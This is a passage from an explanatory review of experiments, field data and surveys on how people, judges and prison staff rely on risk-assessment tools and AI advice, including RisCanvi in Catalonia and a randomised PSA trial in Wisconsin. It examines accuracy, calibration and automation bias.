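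Jones and colleagues then repeated the comparison with 420 students, whom they randomly assigned to receive feedback or not. This time the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Students had been 95% sure of their correct answers on average. With feedback, a chatbot that had always been right until then led 67% of students to abandon their correct answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not significant.

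Some students in this experiment saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer, which is closer to a risk score than a conversation is. They gave in much less often than students who conversed with the AI. With feedback, 25% followed the reliable source and 6% followed the unreliable one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. The pattern was the same as in the conversations, but the risk of being misled was smaller.

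The design made it unusually hard for students to learn how accurate the chatbot was without feedback. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each student had got two wrong, and the chatbot agreed with the student on two of the four whatever its accuracy. Like the juror who is right 50% of the time, students could learn nothing about the chatbot's accuracy from its agreement with them.

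Students could also sometimes tell right advice from wrong without any record of the chatbot's accuracy. In the second experiment, when the chatbot disagreed with them on the first question, they accepted its answer 88% of the time if it was right and 54% if it was wrong. Their confidence in their own answers averaged 93% on these early questions, but only 23% on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of a question to notice a false argument. If so, people will find an AI's errors hardest to detect in the cases where they most need its help.

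### Practice before real cases

Courts can't give staff immediate feedback on reoffending, but staff could judge old cases with known outcomes and then compare their answers with the system's. In a doctoral thesis from Barcelona, *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios*, Estévez Almenzar (2025) tested a short version of this exercise with 240 people from five European countries. Participants read partly synthetic prisoner profiles containing the 23 items that RisCanvi uses to predict violent reoffending, and chose one of five risk levels for each prisoner.

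Participants first judged five practice cases without help. They then saw a table of their own answers beside the system's, and half of them also saw the correct answers. After that they judged 15 new cases, giving an answer before and after seeing the system's suggestion. The system was right 95%, 50% or 5% of the time. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment in the thesis and had done no practice.

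Any accuracy people lose after seeing suggestions from a system that is almost always wrong comes from following bad advice, and any they gain with one that is almost always right comes from following good advice. The table shows these changes in percentage points.

| Practice | Hard cases, 5% system | Hard cases, 95% system | Easy cases, 5% system | Easy cases, 95% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
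| None | −15 | +4 | −13 | +5 |
| Own and system's answers | −13 | +10 | −11 | +3 |
| Own, system's and correct answers | −8 | +6 | −11 | −1 |

In hard cases, practice that showed people the correct answers roughly halved the damage from the bad system without shrinking the benefit of the good one. In easy cases, practice did little to reduce the damage, and the benefit of the good system disappeared. Losing that benefit may not be a real drawback, because the group that practiced was already right 93% of the time before seeing any suggestions and had little room to improve.

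These differences are weak evidence because each figure comes from only 20 people and the groups differed considerably before they saw any advice. In hard cases, the three groups with the bad system started at 54%, 39% and 43% accuracy. Estévez Almenzar concludes that seeing correct answers during practice protected people from the bad system in hard cases, because accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount without practice but not with it. Showing that practice helped would require testing whether the two losses differed from each other.

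The thesis repeated the experiment with another 240 people, who decided whether two photographs showed the same person. For hard pairs, practice with the correct answers reduced the loss caused by the bad system from 14 points to 4 and raised the gain from the good system from 7 points to 14. This is the most encouraging result in the thesis, because people followed bad advice less and good advice more. Practice without the correct answers hardly helped with hard pairs (a loss of 12 points and a gain of 7). For easy pairs, it increased the loss caused by the bad system from 3 points to 13.

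Practice also changed what people thought of the risk tool. Without practice, participants who judged reoffending found the 5% accurate system as useful as the 95% accurate one. After practice, those who judged easy cases rated the accurate system significantly higher. But the bad system still lowered their accuracy by 11 points, compared with 13 for people who had not practised. As with the chatbot, the system's accuracy affected people's opinions of it more than their decisions.

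Five practice cases are enough to tell a system that is nearly always right from one that is nearly always wrong, but no court would knowingly choose between those two. More realistic differences take more cases to detect. A system that is 60% accurate has about a one in five chance of doing at least as well over five cases as one that is 90% accurate.

A system's accuracy may also change after practice ends. In an earlier experiment, Estévez Almenzar changed the systems' accuracy during the task and told some participants whenever it changed, but not whether it had improved or worsened. On easy photographs, participants who were not told kept relying on a system that had started well and then deteriorated, and their accuracy fell. Those who were told avoided this. Telling participants made no such difference in the reoffending cases, possibly because they had never recognised that the system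 was accurate to begin with.

#### The same accuracy but different errors

Even long practice with feedback may leave people with the wrong impression of an AI. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) reports experiments with a total of 901 people on three tasks, including predicting reoffending from real defendants' records. The experiments compared simulated systems that were equally accurate but made different errors. Some erred on cases that most people get wrong, others on cases that most people get right, and others at random. Participants judged 25 cases with feedback on their own and the system's performance, then 25 more without feedback, and were paid for each correct answer.

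People rated the systems with human-like errors as more accurate, although these systems were not. When a system disagreed with them, people were also more likely to accept its answer if its errors were human-like. Mistakes that almost anyone could have avoided seem to damage trust more than mistakes that most people would have made.

This preference works against people's interests. People can gain the most from a system that is right where they are usually wrong, and they can most easily catch its mistakes. In an exploratory analysis, such systems improved people's accuracy slightly more than systems with human-like errors did. But people also fell further short of the full benefit, because they rejected too much of the advice that contradicted them.

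### Confidence in each case

A system could also state how likely it is to be right in each case. These scores are *well calibrated* if they match how often the system is right. For example, a well-calibrated system is right in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence.

Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, but 90% in one half of the cases and 50% in the other. A juror is right 70% of the time in both halves. If the juror knows only the AI's overall accuracy, they have no reason to prefer its answers to their own, since either choice gives 70% accuracy. If calibrated scores show which half a case belongs to, the juror can follow the AI in the first half and keep their own answers in the second. This raises their accuracy to 80% without the juror or the AI getting better at judging cases.

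Badly calibrated scores can be worse than no scores. If the AI reports 90% confidence in the half of cases where it is right only 50% of the time, and 50% confidence in the other half, the same strategy lowers the juror's accuracy to 60%. An AI that reports 95% confidence in every case is also badly calibrated. The juror would accept every recommendation and be right 70% of the time, but the scores would not help the juror choose between recommendations.

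None of the criminal experiments above compared people who saw such scores with people who did not. In the lie-detection experiment, displayed confidence influenced people even though the researchers had assigned it at random. In the thesis from Barcelona, every suggestion about a prisoner came with an estimated probability of reoffending, but the misleading system still lowered the accuracy of participants who had not practised by 13 to 15 points. Both results suggest that people respond to the numbers a system displays but cannot tell whether those numbers are sound.

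People may also have some sense of which cases are hard without seeing a confidence score. In their first bail study, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues did not show participants how confident any system was. The researchers knew each defendant's COMPAS risk score, however, and treated a score near the middle of the scale as a sign that the case was difficult. Participants agreed with the program less often in these cases. When the program correctly predicted a new offence, the researchers estimated agreement at about 98% for the clearest cases, falling by about five points with each of four steps in difficulty.

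This does not prove that participants were judging the program's advice. Their own first answers probably also varied more in difficult cases, which would lower agreement even among people who ignored the program. A confidence score is useful only if it adds information that people could not already see in the file. When the record is mixed, a judge can already see that the case is uncertain, so a score that only reflects that uncertainty will not help much.

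### Why one figure is not enough

An overall accuracy figure helps people decide how much to rely on an AI system, since they should follow it when it is more accurate than they are. But the figure is the same for every recommendation, so people can't use it to tell which ones to reject. They can only judge that by how sure they are of their own answers.

People may need to respond quite differently to two AI systems with the same accuracy figure. Suppose a judge and an AI are each right in 70 of 100 cases with two possible answers. If the AI makes its 30 errors in the same cases as the judge, the two never disagree, and the advice cannot improve any decision. If the AI makes its errors in 30 of the cases that the judge gets right, they disagree in 60 cases, and each is right in half of them. A judge who knew when to follow the AI in those 60 cases could get all 100 right, but nobody could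 tell that from the 70% figure.

To decide which advice to reject, people need to know where the system fails. In the tissue experiment, the AI was wrong on every sample with 60% light cells and right on all the others. Students learned that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, which gave them a reason to check all 60 samples. If they had known that it misread samples with a narrow majority of light cells, they could have checked only those.

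Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that future studies of bail could give the program's accuracy separately for different types of crime or defendant. Their own data can be split more simply, by what the program predicted. The published responses imply that it predicted a new offence for 16 of the 50 defendants and was right about 12 of them, or 75%. (The article's text gives the number as 18, but 16 fits both its table of responses and the stated accuracy of 68%.) It predicted no offence for the other 34 and was right about 22 of them, or 65%. Participants who knew this would have had more reason to accept a prediction of reoffending than a prediction of no offence. But these figures would not have given the average participant, who was right 60% of the time, a reason to reject either kind of prediction. To provide such a reason, the researchers would have to find a group of cases in which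 the program did worse than the people it was advising.

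## How judges and prison staff use risk scores

Staff in Catalan prisons rarely contradict the risk tool RisCanvi. Jordi Camps, an official responsible for rehabilitation, told AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matched the tool's result in at least 95% of cases. Telos, a magazine of the Fundación Telefónica, cites a 2021 article in the newspaper La Vanguardia reporting that staff had contradicted the tool in 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009.

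The tool is much less successful at identifying people who will reoffend. An official report from 2014 measured its accuracy, apparently counting a medium or high rating as a prediction of reoffending. According to AlgorithmWatch, the same data show that 82% of people with such a rating did not reoffend. This figure and the one for staff approval are percentages of different groups, so together they don't show that staff approve the tool's mistakes.

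### A thousand prisoners

The 2014 report put RisCanvi's *sensitivity* at 77% and its *specificity* at 57%. Sensitivity is the share of reoffenders whom the tool had rated medium or high. (AlgorithmWatch describes it as the share of people rated medium or high who reoffended, but that share is the 18%.) Specificity is the share of people who did not reoffend whom the tool had rated low. The three figures fit together if about 11% of prisoners reoffended. For 1,000 prisoners, that gives these numbers:

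| RisCanvi rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 85 | 383 | 468 |
| Low | 25 | 507 | 532 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

The 18% is 85 of the 468 people rated medium or high, while the 3.2% is 32 of all 1,000 people. Most of the 1,000 were rated low, and low ratings were right 95% of the time.

Staff contradicted 32 ratings. If all 32 were wrong, staff caught 32 of the tool's 408 errors, and if all 32 were right, they caught none and added 32 mistakes. Staff therefore followed between 92% and 100% of the wrong ratings and between 95% and 100% of the right ones. They left most of the errors uncorrected in either case, but this does not prove automation bias, because they may have had no way to recognise the errors. Even someone who knew that a prisoner had exactly an 18% chance of reoffending could reasonably call the risk raised, since people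 with a low rating had a chance of less than 5%, yet 82 out of 100 such prisoners would not reoffend.

The justice department could check whether staff recognise the tool's mistakes by comparing reoffending after ratings that staff changed with reoffending after ratings they kept. If staff lowered medium and high ratings at random, about 18% of the people whose ratings they lowered would reoffend. If only 5% did, staff would have been identifying people the tool had overrated. The roughly 2,870 cases in which staff contradicted the tool might be enough for this comparison, although many may involve people who stayed in prison or risks other than reoffending.

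To prove automation bias, the department would also need to know how staff would have rated the same prisoners without the tool. They might have reached most of the same ratings on their own, like the radiologists who read knee scans. The department could ask staff for a rating before they see the tool's result, or withhold the result for a random group. Staff would show automation bias if they often replaced a correct rating with the tool's wrong one, and did so more readily than the tool's record justified.

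The table also combines percentages from two different sets of prisoners as though they were the same. The 3.2% covers every use of the tool over about twelve years, while the 18% comes from an earlier study of reoffending.

### Newer figures on RisCanvi

The audit by Dribia Data Research used newer data, which tracked reoffending until 2020 among people who left prison in 2015. The auditors counted only a high rating as a prediction of reoffending, so their results are not directly comparable with the 2014 ones. The complete version of the tool had given a high rating to 28% of those who reoffended violently and to 10% of those who did not. For reoffending of any kind, the figures were 19% and 6%. The 19% (18.72% in the audit) is the share of reoffenders who had a high rating, while the older 18% is the share of people with a high rating who reoffended.

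So a high rating was nearly three times as common among violent reoffenders as among other people. But the share of people with a high rating who reoffend violently also depends on how common violent reoffending is. If 5% of prisoners reoffend violently, 13% of those with a high rating will do so, and this figure rises to 26% if 11% of prisoners reoffend violently. The share can therefore be twice as large in one prison population as in another, even if the tool separates reoffenders from others equally well in both.

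The auditors found RisCanvi about as good as comparable foreign tools, with an AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending. Desmarais (2024) reported in Euronews that the algorithmic auditing company Eticas had found "substantial deficiencies" in the tool's reliability. Both findings can be right, because the foreign tools also make many mistakes.

The agreement rate covers only assessments that staff carried out. Ara reported that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, either because staff had not made one or because it had expired after six months. For these prisoners, the tool's accuracy and the staff's trust in it made no difference.

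The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025. Dribia estimated that a machine learning model could raise the share of reoffenders who get a high rating by 10 to 20 percentage points, without more false alarms. A change of that size would be a natural test of whether staff follow a better tool more. But staff already agree with the algorithm so often that overall agreement could rise by only about three points, so researchers would have to compare which ratings staff contradict before and after the change.

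### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers know how often a judge agrees with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) without seeing its advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demands cash bail. The county's rules turn the PSA's scores into a recommendation of one or the other. The judge received the scores and the recommendation in a random half of the cases. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), described the trial as the first real-world randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions in criminal justice.

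The interim data cover 1,891 cases. The researchers present their results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final findings.

| PSA recommendation | Judge agreed without seeing it | Judge agreed after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 85% (510 of 599) | 89% (543 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Either | 70% (659 of 943) | 76% (716 of 948) |

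Judges who had seen the tool's recommendation agreed with it in about 76% of cases. The trial's data show that judges who had not seen it agreed with it in 70% of cases, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report 70% as the rate for those who had. Most of the agreement therefore arose without the tool influencing the judge. Some would arise by chance. If judges had imposed cash bail on the same number of people at random, their decisions would have matched the recommendation about 57% of the time.

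Judges agreed with the advice 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, with a margin of error of about four points. Seeing the advice removed just under a fifth of the disagreements, which is close to its effect on the online participants studied by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues. The share of defendants facing cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2% without the advice and 25.6% with it, so the advice did not make judges harsher or more lenient overall.

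#### Measuring mistakes that nobody sees

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as correct if the judge demanded cash bail from someone who would otherwise have missed court or committed a new crime, or released someone who would have done neither. Nobody knows what people who faced cash bail would have done on a signature bond, so the researchers could not calculate how many mistakes judges made, but random assignment let them calculate whether the number changed.

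Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, and judges release 750 in each. Without the advice, 600 of those released stay out of trouble and 150 do not. With it, 620 do and 130 do not, so judges make 20 fewer mistaken releases. Because defendants were assigned at random, each half should contain about the same number who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges release 20 more of these people, 20 fewer must face needless bail. The advice has therefore prevented 40 mistakes, though the total number of mistakes remains unknown. This reasoning requires that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if, for example, judges warned defendants about their scores and the warning changed their behavior.

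In the real trial, the advice made no statistically significant difference to the error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. It also didn't significantly change the rate of needless bail or mistaken releases when each was measured separately. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say the trial had reasonable statistical power and conclude that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice.

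The trial's result is weaker evidence about accuracy than it appears. The advice raised agreement by only about 6 cases in 100. If it changed that many decisions, and two thirds of the changes were improvements, the error rate would have fallen by two percentage points. A rough calculation from the published totals gives a margin of error of five to seven points either way, before adjusting for differences between defendants. The trial is therefore good evidence that judges changed few decisions, but it was too small to show whether those decisions got better or worse.

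#### Whether judges should have followed it more

Judges rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations they saw. Whether they relied on the tool too little depends on how it would have done alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could not calculate this exactly, so they worked out the best and worst results consistent with the data. They found that always following the PSA would have led to more needless cash bail without clearly reducing mistaken releases.

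How the judges compare with the tool depends on how heavily people weigh needless bail against mistaken release. For missed court dates, the judges' unaided decisions were clearly better than the tool's if needless bail counts at least 1.63 times as heavily as a mistaken release. For new violent crime, they were clearly better if needless bail counts at least 0.35 times as heavily. The tool was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried.

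The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, but only about 5% of defendants were involved in a new violent crime. If new violent crime is the standard, most of these recommendations must count as mistakes, although some concerned people who were likely to miss court.

The researchers also looked for cases in which judges should follow the PSA, using new crime as the outcome. The best simple rule was to follow it only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the PSA had flagged a risk of violence. On the most cautious estimate, this rule would have lowered the error rate by only 0.4 percentage points. On this evidence, persuading judges to follow the PSA more often would have done little to reduce errors, even in well-chosen cases.

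### Other courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Much of the research behind this compares courts before and after they adopted a tool, so other changes at the same time may explain the results. A meta-analysis of 22 studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower where courts used a tool. If real, this effect would not be small, since it would reduce an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak.

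One of the stronger studies, by Stevenson and Doleac (2024), examined a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges often departed from the tool's recommendations, and its influence declined over time. These departures were related to defendants' age, marital status, employment and race. Black defendants tended to receive longer sentences relative to the recommendation, so judges' discretion may have introduced bias as well as useful information. In a simulation, always following the tool reduced imprisonment and slightly increased reoffending. Whether judges should have followed it more often therefore depends partly on how someone weighs those two outcomes.

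Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The judges who did better were much less likely to release people in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which was a weak predictor of future misconduct. This suggests that some judges know when to reject a score because they pick better evidence from the rest of the file. An average for all judges can therefore hide both good and bad overrides.

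Studies without a randomised trial need another way to deal with unseen outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used the chance assignment of pretrial cases to judges of different strictness. A lenient judge releases some people whom a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour shows what similar people jailed by the strict judge might have done. For people whom even the most lenient judge would jail, the researchers had to try different assumptions.

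Their simulation suggested that replacing judges' decisions with a machine learning algorithm's could reduce crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. The algorithm was different from the PSA. The simulation gives an idea of what better predictions could achieve, but not of how much of that benefit would remain if judges chose which predictions to follow.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. However, they draw mainly on American studies of judges, and prison staff in Catalonia work differently.

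### Professionals and crowd workers

In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) tested laypeople and also professionals who use RisCanvi. The study had 541 participants from an online platform and 68 specialists, who were data scientists or had a background in criminology, psychology or prison work. Everyone judged how likely 11 people were to return to prison within two years for a violent crime. The profiles were partly synthetic, and three of the 11 people had reoffended. Participants outside the control groups then saw a prediction from a machine learning version of RisCanvi and could revise their own.

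Criminology and prison specialists revised 37% of their predictions, crowd workers 26% and data scientists 13%. Professional experience did not make people ignore the tool. But the specialists' first predictions were generally further from the tool's, so they had more reason to change them. Some professionals also believed they were using the RisCanvi they knew from work, despite instructions to the contrary.

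Revising usually improved predictions. Across all the specialists, the average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The tool's AUC was 0.75 on the cases used after the first round, so specialists with the tool still did slightly worse than the tool alone. With only three reoffenders among 11 cases, a different choice of cases could easily have changed these figures. The study also had no comparison group without the tool, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the case.

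In the first round of Portela and colleagues' study, the tool's AUC was only 0.61 on the selected cases, so they exchanged two cases to bring it closer to its usual level. Among crowd workers who saw risk levels and percentages, the AUC of revised predictions was 0.61 in the first round and 0.67 in the second. Better advice led to better predictions, but this would have happened even if people had followed the tool equally in both rounds. The researchers did not report whether people revised their predictions more often when the tool was more accurate.

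In the second round, crowd workers who knew they would see the tool's prediction also made worse first predictions than people who never saw it (an AUC of 0.58 against 0.65 in one comparison). The control group had only 17 people, so the difference may be due to chance. Portela and colleagues suggest that people may make less effort when they expect to be able to correct their answer. If so, asking staff to judge first might not show how well they judge without a tool.

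### Scores that were calculated wrongly

Researchers can sometimes test whether staff spot a bad score without knowing how the case turned out. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-welfare hotline who decided which reports of maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some of them incorrect risk scores, so the researchers could treat a score as wrong if it differed from the one the system should have calculated.

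Staff changed their decisions after the tool came into use, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow it when the score was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. This difference is the best field evidence here that professionals can follow a tool selectively, and studies that measure only overall agreement cannot show it.

The hotline study does not show that staff can tell when a correctly calculated score will turn out wrong. A calculation error may produce a score that conflicts with facts staff can see in the record. A correctly calculated score may give no such warning, because a prisoner with a long criminal history who never reoffends may look exactly like one who does. The hotline staff also dealt with children's safety, so the result may not apply to bail or parole.

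### Why prison staff agree so often

Prison staff agreed with RisCanvi 97% of the time, while 17% of participants in the first mock-jury experiment complied with the wrong assessment. The mock-jury figure covers only incorrect cases, but a large gap remains when we count only RisCanvi's wrong ratings. In the example of 1,000 prisoners, staff followed at least 92% of those.

How easily people can see an error explains more of the difference in agreement. The mock jurors read statements that plainly contradicted the AI, while people judging a forecast of reoffending have no such clear evidence to check it against. When Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked laypeople to predict reoffending, their final answers matched 75% of the program's wrong predictions and about 78% of all its predictions. The overall figure is close to the 76% for judges in Dane County, so laboratory participants can agree with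 an AI about as often as some professionals do. It is still unclear why agreement in Catalan prisons is about 20 points higher.

One likely reason for the high agreement is that prison staff supply much of the information behind the score. In focus groups held by Portela and colleagues, professionals said they sometimes balanced a higher rating on one factor with a lower one on another so that the final score matched what they thought appropriate. Staff who do this don't need to contradict the tool, so the high agreement would partly reflect their own judgment rather than the tool's influence. The PSA leaves less room for such adjustments because it uses age, charges and court records, and judges agree with it less. But only six people in these focus groups worked for the justice department, and nobody has measured how often staff adjust the factors. Judges also differ from prison staff in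 other ways, such as deciding on release rather than confirming a rating.

Fear of blame could have a similar effect. If a prisoner reoffends after an official has lowered a high rating, the official may have to explain the decision, while someone who kept the rating can point to the tool. People who worry about this should be more willing to raise ratings than to lower them. The Dane County judges did the opposite, rejecting 48% of the cash bail recommendations they saw but only 11% of the release recommendations. Prison officials may be more cautious than judges. A count of how many of the 2,870 contradictions raised the rating and how many lowered it would show whether they are.

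Habit is another possibility, but the evidence on it is mixed. Judges in Virginia relied on the tool less over time. In the study by Portela and colleagues, participants' predictions moved closer to the tool's as they worked through the cases, including the initial predictions they made before seeing its result. Staff who have used RisCanvi for years may have learned to rate prisoners much as the tool does. If so, comparing their ratings before and after they see the score would understate its influence. A fairer comparison would need ratings from equally qualified people who have never worked with it.

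## Surveys of trust in AI among the public and legal professionals

In 2020, Californians voted against replacing cash bail with algorithmic risk assessments. *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024) reports that opponents had spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the assessments as discriminatory. Surveys can help explain such votes because they show which uses of AI people accept and the reasons they give. They are a much poorer guide to how people treat an AI's advice in a particular case, since staff may follow a risk tool that they dislike or that voters would reject.

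### Does accuracy win public support?

Bansak and Paulson surveyed about 9,000 Americans, of whom 4,784 considered whether to jail defendants before trial and the rest considered bank loans. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers and chose the better one in each pair. A pair could be two judges, two algorithms or one of each. For the jail decisions, the decision-makers' profiles gave the rate of crime among defendants released by mistake, and the percentages of white and of minority defendants jailed by mistake. The researchers varied these figures at random to measure how much each affected people's choices.

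Respondents' choices depended heavily on performance. Lowering the crime rate by ten percentage points raised a decision-maker's chance of being chosen by about 11 points. The same reduction in mistaken jailing of minority defendants raised it by about 8 points, compared with about 6 points for white defendants. When judges and algorithms competed directly, these effects were almost identical for both, so respondents did not hold algorithms to a different standard.

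However, respondents preferred judges. When choosing between a judge and an algorithm, they chose the judge 7.6 percentage points more often, although the two performed equally well on average. They chose an algorithm as often as an otherwise identical judge only when the algorithm's crime rate was about 8 points lower. The preference for judges was stronger among Republicans (12.7 points) than among Democrats (4.5 points).

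Choices also varied with people's existing beliefs. Respondents who thought that algorithms were fairer and better at preventing crime in the real world chose the judge 44% of the time, compared with 63% for those who thought this of humans. By the estimates above, a difference of about 17 points in the crime rate would shift choices by the same amount. Some respondents may have doubted the figures they were shown, and people could also doubt the accuracy figures that a court publishes for its tool.

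Respondents' stated priorities did not always match their choices. When asked directly, 26% named racial fairness as their top priority and 20% named a low rate of mistaken jailing. But in their choices, closing a 20-point gap between white and minority defendants mattered no more than reducing mistaken jailing by three points in both groups. Respondents had to work out the gap themselves, which may have reduced its influence. Bansak and Paulson also suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may give the answer they think others expect.

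The algorithms in this survey made the decisions themselves. Someone who would not let an algorithm jail people might still welcome its advice to a judge, so the results probably understate support for the tools that most courts use.

In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 American adults to judge proposals for algorithms in government programmes. Whether people thought an algorithm would be efficient depended most on its accuracy, but whether they thought it fair or acceptable depended most on the policy area. Support also rose if the people affected would receive notice, an explanation and a chance to be heard, and if a human took part in the decision.

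German respondents seemed less concerned with procedure. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, more than 3,000 people chose between algorithms for predictive policing or, in part of the research, for predicting skin cancer. They gave up transparency and public involvement in the design for small gains in effectiveness. These findings need not conflict with Haim and Yogev's, since a hearing, unlike a say in the design, helps someone contest a decision. The study defined effectiveness as the share of real cases that the algorithm detected. An algorithm that predicted a burglary everywhere would score 100% on this measure, so the result does not show that people would accept more false alarms.

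Some objections have little to do with accuracy. *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning* found that people generally opposed the use of race and gender in algorithms that assess pretrial risk. It also points out that leaving this information out can make outcomes worse for minorities and women. A court could therefore lose public support if it made its tool more accurate by using information that people think it should not use.

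### Judges' trust and the wish for testing

A smaller 2024 survey asked roughly 150 people recruited online how far they would trust AI in five uses by judges: deciding bail eligibility, setting bail costs, deciding sentence length, setting the fines and fees that accompany a sentence, and helping to write legal decisions. Respondents trusted AI more with decisions about money than with decisions about liberty, and they trusted it least to decide sentence length.

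People who believed that judges trust AI trusted it more themselves. For each additional point of trust they attributed to judges on a seven-point scale, their own trust was 0.29 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that judges significantly shape public opinion. But they did not vary what respondents heard about judges, and people who like AI may assume that judges like it too. Perceived trust among judges also accounted for only 4.5% of the variation in respondents' own trust.

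In written comments, many respondents wanted extensive testing before courts used AI in real cases. These comments are the survey's closest link to accuracy, though only a loose one. The researchers used ChatGPT to find themes in the comments and checked its quotations, but they don't report how many people asked for testing. They also didn't show respondents any test results, so we can't learn from the survey whether a good result would have increased trust.

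### Police and legal professionals

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, surveyed 1,019 Americans who had worked in policing or law. About 42% were lawyers or law students, 31% paralegals and 29% police or other law enforcement staff; some people belonged to more than one group. Fewer than 30 were judges. The survey took place in October and November 2022, before the public release of ChatGPT.

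The researchers did not ask whether respondents had used algorithms at work, because earlier interviews suggested that most legal professionals did not recognise common tools as algorithms or AI. This is a problem for any survey on the subject, because a lawyer who says she distrusts AI may be thinking of a robot judge rather than the risk score in her client's file.

In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of eight real defendants from Broward County and estimated how likely each was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. All respondents saw the same second estimate, but the researchers randomly attributed it to an experienced judge, a survey of 286 people or an algorithm based on thousands of past records.

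Most respondents (79%) moved less than halfway from their first answers towards the advice. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. In a similar earlier experiment, the general public also gave an algorithm 6% more weight than a judge, so professional experience seems to make little difference to this preference.

In the second experiment, respondents were asked whether they would issue a search warrant after a suspect had been identified with 75% certainty. Support was about 5% higher when the identification came from facial recognition or an eyewitness than when it came from an anonymous informant. The results show no significant difference between reliance on algorithms and reliance on eyewitnesses, although Kennedy and colleagues write in their introduction that respondents relied more on algorithms.

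In the third, respondents sentenced a first offender who had pleaded guilty to a cocaine offence. State guidelines suggested 5 to 15 years, but an adviser recommended two years. Respondents stayed closer to the adviser's recommendation when it came from a probation officer or the prosecutors than when it came from a judge or an algorithm. One explanation the researchers offer is that leniency is more convincing from someone people expect to ask for a harsher sentence. If so, an adviser's apparent motives can influence people as much as its expertise does.

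#### Accuracy as an assumption

Kennedy and colleagues deliberately avoided wording that might suggest how accurate each source had been, so their survey can't show how much a stated accuracy figure matters compared with a tool's other features. Only the warrant experiment gave a figure for certainty, and that figure was 75% for every source.

The few respondents who said they trusted the algorithm gave accuracy as their main reason. Their only evidence of this was a description of the algorithm as a statistical analysis of many past cases. One respondent wrote that the algorithm was, "I assume, ... reasonably objective". Those who distrusted it said that they did not know how it worked, that no algorithm can predict irrational behaviour, or that they preferred their own experience.

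A belief that AI is accurate can support trust even when nobody has tested the belief, and contrary information may not remove that trust. *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward, 2018) found that people trusted algorithms more than other sources even when told that humans were just as good at the task.

#### How large is the gap between words and actions?

At the end of the survey, respondents commented on the growing use of algorithms in bail and sentencing, and more of their comments were negative than positive. Kennedy and colleagues contrast this scepticism with respondents' willingness to use the advice. They quote one person who wrote that algorithms "aren't super reliable for human behaviors" but changed every forecast to match the algorithm's, and another who wrote that "Algorithms are good" but completely ignored the algorithm's advice.

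These examples show that what people say about AI and what they do can diverge, but not how often. Much of what respondents did is also consistent with what they said. They claimed to trust their own judgment most, and they mostly kept to it. A lawyer can be sceptical of algorithms and still give one more weight than a judge she has never met, because choosing between two outside opinions doesn't require her to think highly of either. The National Judicial College found a similar mixture of views in a survey of 369 judges that Kennedy and colleagues cite. In that survey, 65% said AI was useful against bias but should never completely replace a judge's discretion.

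### Equally persuasive but less trusted

A better test measures trust and influence in the same people, with the same advice from a human and an AI. Aydin and Malle (2024), in *Dissociated Responses to AI*, did this in two studies, using a parole case and an insanity plea case that had each divided people almost evenly in a pretest. Participants rated their support for granting parole or accepting the plea from 0 to 100, read an adviser's argument for or against, then rated their support again. The adviser was either a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor", and the arguments were otherwise the same.

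In the first study, with 196 participants, arguments moved support by 5 to 9 points in the direction the adviser argued for. The AI was about as persuasive as the human. The data favoured "no difference" between them by about four to one for parole, but only by two to one for the insanity plea, which is inconclusive.

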